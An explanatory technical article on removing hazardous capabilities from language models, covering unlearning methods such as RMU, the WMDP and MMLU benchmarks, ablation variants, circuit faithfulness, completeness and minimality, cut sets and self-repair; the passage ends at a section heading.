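# Choosing between broad and narrow interventions to remove a language model capability

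## What it means to remove a capability, and what makes an intervention broad or narrow

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It acquires abilities that its developers did not individually choose, and some of them are hazardous. Hazardous knowledge can overlap with useful knowledge, as when the same biology helps with both vaccines and pathogens. A developer who wants to remove the hazardous knowledge while keeping the useful knowledge can intervene on the model's training data, its weights, or the values it computes while it runs.

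A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts or trains it to show the ability, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Removing a capability therefore takes more than stopping a behaviour. A narrow intervention might set a few thousand weights to zero, while a broad one might try to remove most of the model's knowledge of a scientific field.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write what happens next as a running sum:

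$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what that layer's attention part adds, and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward part adds. Researchers usually call the feed-forward part the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and the running sum the residual stream. A later part can build on what an earlier part added to the stream, or cancel it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

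The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one and brings information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. Rai and colleagues describe a pair of heads in a small model that continues repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared once, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "D" the two heads together raise the probability of "urs". Such a pair is a simple circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are its neurons.

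Weights are the numbers in these matrices. They stay fixed after training, whatever the input. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular input. An activation vector is a point in a high-dimensional space, so a property such as "this request is harmful" can correspond to a direction in that space rather than to a single neuron. Such a direction is a weighted mixture of many neurons.

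The parts of a model that an engineer can name, such as neurons and attention heads, do not correspond to individual capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers, so deleting a neuron will rarely remove exactly one capability.

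### Ablation, and why its variants disagree

The usual way to find out what a component does is to switch it off and measure how much worse the model gets. Researchers call this ablation. The difficulty is that later layers expect a value from every component, so "off" has to mean some replacement value, and there are several candidates:

- Zero ablation substitutes zero.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over many inputs.
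- Resample ablation substitutes the value the component took on some other, randomly drawn input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses a matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.

Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 9 and 11. Replacing it with 10 erases the variation, which is all the information it carried about the input. Replacing it with 0 erases the same information and also gives later layers a value that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the effect of the unfamiliar value spoofing. To isolate deletion, they proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the neuron's value with the constant that harms performance least.

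The comparison used GPT-2-small, an early, small language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the harm under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the harm under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The paper attributes all of the extra harm under the other methods to spoofing. The variants also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.825 for mean ablation. So if a developer zeroes a head and the model loses a hazardous skill, the developer may have deleted something the skill needed, or may have disrupted the layers downstream.

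### Unlearning and its three kinds of data

Ablation starts from a component. Unlearning starts from examples of what the model should lose, and further training then decides which weights change. The examples of unwanted material are the forget data; examples of what the model should keep are the retain data. One standard recipe, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, set out along with its many variants, minimises

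$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term pushes down the probability of the forget answers. Used alone it tends to wreck the rest of the model, so the second term holds up the probability of the retain answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Yang and colleagues object that the first term suppresses particular strings of words. The fact behind the words may survive, and the formula leaves the lost probability free to go anywhere, including to gibberish.

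Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It scrambles the model's activations on forget text and keeps its activations on retain text near their original values. For biosecurity, the forget text came from research papers. The retain text came from Wikipedia articles on general subjects, because retain text too close to the target tended to reteach the model what it had just unlearned.

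That choice leaves a gap between the two data sets, where most problems occur, and adjacent data fills that gap. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) defines adjacent knowledge as concepts closely related to the forget data but not themselves harmful, and builds open-ended test questions from keywords in the forget samples. For example, if the forget data covers methods for reconstructing viruses, an introductory virology course is adjacent, unlike an article on the Roman Senate.

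An evaluation without adjacent data can make an intervention look narrower than it is. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how far unlearning shifts a model's sensitivity to its own weights (roughly, how strongly its prediction error on a given text responds to a small change in each weight). When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, the sensitivity shifted by 7.05% on forget text, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on general text. The forget and general figures alone would suggest a narrow intervention, but the error ranges of the forget and adjacent figures overlap.

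The damage also seems to be greater on data closer to the forget data. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's answers degrade more on retained samples whose activations are nearer to those of the forget data. Some researchers therefore give nearby samples more weight in training. Others, as in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), keep them out of training and use them only for measurement, which makes the test fairer. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes a similar effect within a prompt, where unlearned models handle a harmless question on its own but do worse when it follows a mention of the removed subject.

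### Two question sets: WMDP and MMLU

Research in this area repeatedly uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues had experts write questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would have been hazardous. They regard a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because making a weapon also requires the ability to combine that knowledge.

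MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the usual test of what a model can still do after an intervention. It has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*).

The questions in both sets have four options, so guessing scores 25%, which is the baseline for every result. RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions. The model's margin above chance fell from 38.7 points to 6.2, a loss of about 84% of the measurable knowledge. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

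An average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. If the subjects counted equally, a 30-point drop in one would lower the average by about half a point. Li and colleagues looked at the subjects separately and found that scores in college biology and college computer science were largely intact, while those in virology and computer security had fallen steeply. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* also warns that multiple-choice questions may overstate how well a model can still write a long, coherent answer.

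### Lacking knowledge, failing to use it, declining to use it

A model can fail to answer a question correctly for three different reasons. For example, solving $(1+1) \times 2$ requires the rule for the order of operations. One model might not know the rule at all. Another might be able to state the rule but still get the answer wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues observed this in 2020 in GPT-3, which correctly spelled out the acronym for the order of operations but then answered 3. A third model might be able to reach the correct answer, 4, but reply that it does not do arithmetic because a developer has trained it to give that reply.

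An examiner who counts correct answers gives all three models a zero, but what it would take to get a 4 from each differs greatly. Someone has to teach the first model the rule. The second may need only practice or a better prompt, and the third only a request that gets past the refusal. By the definition of a capability given above, only the first model has clearly lost one.

Hazardous knowledge works the same way, and the test format determines which cases an evaluator can tell apart. Li and colleagues scored WMDP by taking whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, so a model that would decline in conversation still produces an answer. A low score suggests that the model either lacks the knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. To distinguish these cases, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input) to pick the right option,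 and it did only slightly better than chance. This is decent evidence that the model doesn't hold the knowledge in an easily readable form, but a linear probe can miss information encoded in more complex ways, and Li and colleagues suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

A single model can also meet some of the three conditions without meeting the others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, impaired several models' ability to write harmful responses and found that the models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the danger. The intervention disrupted the models' use of the knowledge but left much of it in place.

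### Three measures of breadth

"Broad" and "narrow" can refer to the behaviour an intervention removes, the share of the model it changes, or the inputs and stage of training it affects.

An intervention can target a single fact, a topic or an entire field. Ataee and Triantafillou make a related distinction between untraining, which removes the influence of a particular data set, and unlearning, which removes a concept or behaviour regardless of how the model learned it. Making a model forget a set of invented biographies is close to untraining. Lowering its score on the WMDP benchmark is unlearning, because the questions represent a body of knowledge that no list of documents could fully cover.

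The share of the model that an intervention modifies is easy to count but harder to interpret, because a method can modify weights throughout the model and still have almost no effect. In the same experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, training could alter attention and MLP matrices in every layer, but three of the twelve methods shifted the sensitivity measure on forget text by less than 0.1%.

A developer can filter the text before training the model, alter the weights afterwards, or leave the weights alone and screen requests as they arrive. Yang and colleagues describe a screening system that scores each request, neutralises those that score above a threshold, and passes the rest through unchanged.

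| Intervention | Behaviour targeted | Share of the model changed | Inputs and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a subject out of the training text | A topic or a field | Potentially every weight | All inputs, from the start of training |
| RMU (Li and colleagues) | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Weights in three layers | All inputs, after training |
| Pruning (Orgad and colleagues) | Harmful responses of many kinds | About 0.0005–0.001% of weights | All inputs, after training |
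| Screening requests (Yang and colleagues) | Whatever the detector flags | None | Flagged inputs only, during use |

An edit that changes very few weights can still affect many topics. Orgad and colleagues used only malware requests to choose which weights to prune, but setting those weights to zero also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. In a model with 8 billion weights, the pruned share would be about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The knowledge mostly remained in the model, so an edit that affects a wide range of topics doesn't necessarily remove a capability deeply.

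Whichever measure of removal a developer uses, an intervention can do too little or too much. If it does too little, the model may fail a question as originally worded but answer a paraphrase, or recover the skill after a little training. If it does too much, it also removes useful knowledge, as when RMU removed introductory virology along with the hazardous material. Yang and colleagues call these errors under-unlearning and over-unlearning, and show that a single run can produce both, on different samples. Both go unnoticed unless someone tests for remaining access to the capability and for damage to neighbouring subjects. Trying harder to avoid under-unlearning generally raises the risk of over-unlearning, so it is sometimes better to hold back. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would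 justify the loss of general ability.

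## Minimal and complete explanations of a capability

Both errors are easier to avoid if the developer knows which components implement the capability, which circuit research tries to identify. But most of this research looks for a small circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour, while disabling the behaviour requires dealing with every way the model can produce it. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to what to delete.

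### Three tests of a circuit

The usual tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like Li and Janson's about Mary and John at the store. If John gives something away, the right next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

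They measure performance on the task by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. The intact model's average logit difference is 3.56.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced the signal it sends to the output with the one it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names, and noted which replacements changed the score. Then they did the same for the heads that feed those heads. This gave a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Other heads in the circuit lower the right name's score. The researchers left the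 MLPs running throughout, so the circuit explains only the attention heads.

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average score. To compute F(C), they replaced every head outside C with its average over the three-name sentences. They then asked three things of the circuit:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone should score about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
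- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still match after the same damage to both. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- **Minimality.** Every component v in the circuit should matter in some situation. For each v there should be a subset K, not containing v, that gives a large minimality score $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$.

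The completeness test is needed because models can contain redundant circuits. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either one alone is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher has found only one and deletes it from both the proposed circuit and the model, the proposed circuit is empty while the model's behavior is unchanged, so the incompleteness score is large.

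The IOI circuit did well on faithfulness, scoring 0.46 below the full model and so keeping 87% of its score. It also met a lenient standard for minimality, which required every head to change the score by at least 1% of the intact model's value in some situation.

The evidence for completeness was mixed. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. A greedy search that built the set K one head at a time to maximize the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact score. Removing some sets of heads therefore makes the circuit and the model behave very differently from each other, and most of those sets had no obvious interpretation.

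They also built a smaller, naive circuit from the main classes of heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit did, yet random deletions easily showed that it was incomplete. It lacked, among others, the heads that take over copying when the name movers are removed. Because of these backups, removing all the name movers lowered the score by just 5%. A developer who relied on faithfulness alone would have deleted the heads that normally do the copying and left the behaviour nearly intact.

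### Sufficient sets and cut sets

An invented example shows why this mistake matters. Suppose a capability runs if components A and B are both active, or if C and D are both active. Each component also does useful work elsewhere, so removing it causes side effects: 1 unit for A, 6 for B, 2 for C and 5 for D. Assume that these side effects add up when more than one component is removed.

| Components removed | Side effects | Route through A and B | Route through C and D | Capability |
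|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | Broken | Intact | Remains |
| C and D | 7 | Intact | Broken | Remains |
| A and C | 3 | Broken | Broken | Gone |
| A and D | 6 | Broken | Broken | Gone |
| B and C | 8 | Broken | Broken | Gone |
| B and D | 11 | Broken | Broken | Gone |
| All four | 14 | Broken | Broken | Gone |

The pair {A, B} is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that A and B together can produce the capability but neither can alone. The pair is a perfectly faithful explanation of how the model performs the task. It is a bad choice of components to delete, though, because removing both does 7 units of damage and the model can still produce the capability through C and D.

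A developer who saw that failure might decide that the capability is spread throughout the model and remove all four components, which works at a total cost of 14. A developer who knew about both routes could remove just the lower-cost component of each. These two components, {A, C}, form a cut set, meaning that removing them disables every route, and their total cost is 3. In this example, the more complete explanation allows a narrower intervention.

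Let F be 1 when the capability runs and 0 when it doesn't. With K = {A} removed, F is 0 for the circuit {A, B} and 1 for the full model, so the circuit's incompleteness score is 1, the largest possible. In the full set of four, every component passes the minimality test, but only with a well-chosen K. For example, removing A stops the capability if C is already gone, but changes nothing if the rest of the set is intact.

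Testing one component at a time on the intact model would therefore suggest that none of the four matters. A list of the four components isn't enough either, because two of the six pairs fail, so the developer needs to know how the components combine.

The example relies on some favorable assumptions. Real side effects may not add up. If A and C can each substitute for the other in some useful skill, removing both could cause side effects far greater than 3. The narrow option also depends on the list of routes being complete. If the model had a third route through two other components, removing {A, C} would fail just as removing {A, B} did.

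### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general vocabulary for how components combine. It describes a circuit as a graph whose edges carry one component's output into another, and sorts the edges entering a component by how it combines them. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, while an OR gate needs at least one. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share, so losing one weakens the result without stopping it. The invented capability above consists of two AND gates that feed an OR gate.

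To find these gates, researchers can start with an intact run and corrupt one edge, replacing its value with the value from a matched sentence that has a different answer. They can also start with a fully corrupted run and restore one edge to its original value.

Corrupting either input to an AND gate in the intact model stops the output, but restoring only one in the corrupted model does nothing because the other is still corrupted. With an OR gate, corrupting one input does nothing because the other still works, but restoring one brings the output back. Each input to an ADDER gate changes the result by its own amount, whether it is corrupted or restored. Removal therefore finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, and restoration finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates.

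Most automatic methods use removal. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced one of the best known, ACDC, to replace slow manual searches. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, corrupting one edge at a time. If the model's predictions change by less than a threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

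The result is impressively small, but the procedure drops spare routes by design. On the invented capability, a search of this kind that starts with A removes it because deleting it changes nothing, then removes B for the same reason. C and D are now indispensable, so the search returns {C, D}. A search that starts with C returns {A, B}. Conmy and colleagues saw the search order change the result in one of their cases, and they found the method sensitive to the choice of corrupted inputs.

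Chen and colleagues use the gates to identify two sets of edges. The smallest set that reproduces the behaviour contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal does the most damage contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. These match the sufficient set and the cut set of the example. Both sets include every ADDER edge, so removing a capability that many components build up by addition requires cutting many edges.

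The researchers ran the removal and restoration searches separately on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER classes by which search found them. They then deleted one or two edges entering the same component. Deleting one edge did about as much harm as deleting two for AND gates, and little harm for OR gates. For ADDER gates, deleting two did clearly more harm than deleting one. The OR result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers classed edges as OR when the removal search missed them. The comparison between one and two deletions is more informative.

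They then combined both directions in a single search and tested it on three tasks with ACDC, EdgePruning and a third method, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting the combined circuits hurt the model more than deleting equally large circuits found by removal alone, while faithfulness stayed about the same. The combined search was also more repeatable. Over 30 runs of EdgePruning on the IOI task, pairs of 5,000-edge circuits differed in about 510 fewer edges on average.

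Wang and colleagues test "completeness" by comparing the circuit and the model after many kinds of damage. Chen and colleagues use the term differently. They delete the whole circuit and measure how much the model changes. The cut {A, C} passes this deletion test even though it can't run the capability and explains little about it. The deletion test is the more direct one for someone who wants to disable a capability.

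The classification of individual edges is less reliable, because ADDER edges end up in the wrong class if the two searches return circuits of different sizes. The proportions of the three gates also depended heavily on the search method, so they don't reflect the model alone. In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. Deleting only one of two heads that do the same job may therefore achieve little.

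### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers who say that a circuit is minimal can mean quite different things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four notions and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components whose outputs it combines by XOR, an operation in which two equal values cancel. The components compute

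$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2$$

Everything except $v_1$ cancels, so the network's output is just $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it also gives $x_2$ for every input.

| Notion | Requirement on a faithful circuit | Example | Cost to establish in a graph of n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | $v_1$ to $v_5$ | About log n faithfulness tests |
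| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Up to about n² tests |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | About n tests if adding components never breaks faithfulness; otherwise potentially every subset of the circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the model is smaller | $v_1$ | Intractable in the worst case |

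The locally minimal circuit shows why checking components one at a time can mislead. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. Removing any part of the subset-minimal circuit {$v_2$, $v_4$} breaks it, but a different circuit is faithful with only one component.

The low-compute method for finding a subset-minimal circuit depends on monotonicity, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain strict definitions of faithfulness are monotonic. Ordinary faithfulness scores on language models often won't be, because real circuits, such as the IOI circuit, contain components that work against the answer.

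The IOI study's definition of minimality differs from all four notions. In the invented example, the full set {A, B, C, D} passes the IOI study's test because each component matters once a suitable other component is removed. By the definitions in the table, the set isn't even quasi-minimal, because the capability survives the removal of any single component. A circuit that is minimal in the IOI sense can therefore include spare routes that a search for the smallest faithful circuit would remove.

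The same paper connects the smallest circuit to the smallest cut. Its "blocking sets" are groups of components whose alteration breaks every circuit that leaves them out. Under monotonicity, a smallest set that shares at least one member with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit, and a smallest set that shares at least one member with every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. For the invented capability, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, so a cut must take one component from each. Four pairs do that, and the choice among them depends on their side effects. However, a blocking set only has to make the circuit's output differ from the model's by more than some tolerance, and that difference may fall well short of disabling a capability.

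These guarantees take a lot of computing time. Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits that provably match the model on every input in a small region around the test images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, finding such a circuit took about 2,971 seconds on average. A search that only checks samples took 0.23 seconds, but only 46.5% of the circuits it found stayed faithful throughout the region. All the experiments used small vision models, and the verification software can't yet handle the largest current models. So a claim that a language model circuit is cardinally minimal is currently a conjecture.

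### Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

If searches find different circuits for the same behaviour, the model may have several mechanisms that produce it, or the search method may be unstable. Someone planning to remove the behaviour would need to respond differently in each case.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D followed later by A B C, the model must answer D. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training text. They ran ACDC three times per model on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits.

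Edges found on one band also worked on the others, although the circuits looked specialised because different bands gave different edges and rare tokens gave larger circuits. In every model above 70 million weights, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also did no harm. The tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two rules that use different components, which makes the negative result for the bands more credible.

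These 75 circuits probably reflect one mechanism, plus a good deal of noise from the search. This is encouraging for a developer, because the core, or the edges that recur in most runs, is a natural target. However, that set is sufficient for copying tokens but may not be necessary, so a model might still copy them without it.

The paper also found that a common way of scoring circuits can be misleading. Many researchers keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, so a circuit's high score can come from edges that were never selected as part of it.

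Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used sets of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets instead of searching. He gave three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the first step alone gives Simba. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first-step question. Overwriting all 12 flipped the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did.

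Flipping an answer rarely required all 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model. For some of the questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Each of these disjoint subsets is enough to break the right answer but not to produce it, so they are not spare routes to the answer. They are more like cut sets, and a developer who finds several can choose which one to target. The comparison is loose because overwriting the neurons also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The median change in the logits was +4.1 for the wrong answer and −3.7 for the right one.

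Disjoint subsets were also more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was higher). However, the study is small, and Yavuz chose the threshold between the two groups after seeing some of the data. If the pattern held up, the capabilities a model is best at would have the fewest alternative cuts.

A separate experiment of his suggests that zeroing neurons can mislead people about which components to cut. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. The neurons' values were nearly constant across the questions, and the neurons showed no sign of holding facts about any one city. Zeroing them seems to have disturbed the rest of the network, the effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

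### A circuit that grew from 79 heads to 189

Changing the prompts can also change a circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how a model learns a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. If the examples label complaints "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo", the model should label a new complaint "bar". In Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, "reader" heads compare the new sentence with the earlier ones and copy the matching label. "Brake" heads make the model less likely to repeat whichever label came last.

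The researchers measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At the final token, they kept the outputs of 79 heads and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt. The model kept about 60% of its margin on invented labels. When the labels were words that already had a meaning, such as "animal" and "food", the model with the same 79 heads kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that depends on the examples. A head-by-head search found 110 more heads that mattered for these words, which brought the circuit to 189. The researchers had predicted at most ten new heads in the last eight layers, but they found 37.

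On invented labels, the new heads attend to the same places but barely affect the answer. Mapping the capability on invented labels alone would therefore have missed these heads, which a model could use as a backup when the labels are ordinary words. The same worry applies to hazardous capabilities, because a developer maps them on one set of questions and users will ask others.

This circuit isn't strictly minimal. Removing the most important single head lowered the margin by 0.14, and removing the most important reader lowered it by 0.09. Gao and Gao's explanation is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 takes at least seven heads. That makes the readers similar to the inputs of an ADDER gate. But the heads aren't interchangeable, because when the researchers removed 17 of the 20 main readers, amplifying the other three didn't make up for the loss. They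 did not run the IOI study's minimality test, which removes other heads first.

The most useful result for disabling the capability comes from the instruction-tuned model, which was trained to follow users' requests. Removing the 189 heads from that model lowered performance by 0.61 on one kind of invented label and 1.00 on another, while removing every head at that position lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00. The set therefore contains a cut, at least for those prompts and that position. The cut is larger than necessary, though, because some of its heads are brakes, which suppress the capability. Removing only the brakes raised the base model's margin by 1.39, so a developer who deletes part of a circuit without knowing what each component does could strengthen the capability.

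### Making a circuit small enough to check

Testing every subset of a circuit's edges is impractical for large circuits. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 edges has $2^{400}$. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model so that its circuits become small enough to check.

The method adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. In each round, it ranks the edges by their estimated importance, cuts the least important 30%, and trains the adapter so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output. If accuracy on the task falls by more than 5 percentage points, or prediction error on unrelated text rises by more than 5%, it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

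Across four behaviours and eight models, the condensed circuit was smaller than the best circuit from an unmodified model in 30 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of 32, so most of the gain came from retraining. The average reduction was about 18-fold for IOI and for copying repeated tokens, but only 2.7-fold for completing documentation in Python code. Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test every subset. Eleven of these were exactly minimal, with no unnecessary edges, and the other eight had some that could be removed. Even for the eleven minimal circuits, the model could still contain a smaller circuit elsewhere.

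The condensed circuit belongs to a model with an altered computation, so it may not describe the original model. It does match the original's outputs fairly well, because the altered model was trained on the original's full output and not only on correct answers. In 10 of 11 comparisons, it also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an ordinary circuit of the same size.

The evidence about the mechanism is weaker. On the IOI task, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, and earlier research had documented roles for 17 of them. A comparable circuit from the unmodified model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role. Senthil Kumar describes the result as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. The training also doesn't disable the routes that the circuit leaves out, and the method requires the adapted model to perform the task with all its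 edges open. The old routes might therefore still work after a developer deletes the condensed circuit.

### When a minimal explanation is enough

A minimal circuit is often good enough for prediction. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed the hardest completeness test, but they still used it to predict a weakness in the model. The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so they inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. In a second control, where the extra sentence repeated the wrong name, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

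Monitoring is similar, but the developer needs a signal that is present whenever the model uses the capability. Components that only take over after damage don't matter, because the monitored model is undamaged. If both routes in the invented example always run together, watching A and B is enough. If some requests use only C and D, a monitor that watches only A and B will miss them, so the developer has to check the signal on a wide range of requests.

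Disabling a capability is harder because the intervention changes which components matter. It has to block every route to the behaviour, including routes that are idle in the intact model and routes that only some prompts use. A faithful circuit, however small, may not contain a cut set, meaning a set of components whose removal blocks all of these routes. The behaviours in these studies are also much narrower than a field such as virology. No one has a complete circuit for anything that broad, and the IOI circuit failed its hardest completeness test even though the test sentences came from only 15 templates.

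A developer can test a proposed cut without an explanation by removing the components and measuring what the model can still do, but there are many possible cuts to test. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, yet they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Even an incomplete explanation narrows the search, because any cut that works must include at least one component from every sufficient set. For example, a developer who knows only that {A, B} is sufficient can rule out every cut that spares both A and B, even without knowing where the second route is.

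## How the rest of a network compensates for a removed part

A model may still be able to do a task after a developer deletes a component because a second route was already working. Later components may also behave differently, because they read from the residual stream and receive different input once the deleted component stops writing to it. The developer's next step depends on the cause, which can't be identified from a single score before and after the deletion.

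### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The residual stream is a running sum, so an answer's logit is also close to a sum, with one term for each component. A component's direct effect is its own term:

$$\text{DE}_i = w_y \cdot c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector that component $i$ adds to the stream at the final token, and $w_y$ is the row of the output matrix for answer $y$, adjusted for the rescaling step just before that matrix. The direct effect leaves out the component's effect on the answer through later components. The total effect includes it. To measure the total effect, a researcher ablates the component, lets all the later layers recompute, and measures the change in the answer's logit.

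One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, because ablation removes the component's own term and can also break later components that rely on it. In practice it is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit and ablation removes that contribution, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is −2.0. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 2.0. If it falls by only 0.6, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70% of the head's direct effect.

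The 1.4 is a net figure, so if some later components lost 0.5 because they depended on the head, others must have gained 1.9. It also doesn't show whether the gain came from later heads that started promoting the answer or from later heads that stopped suppressing it, since both raise the logit.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

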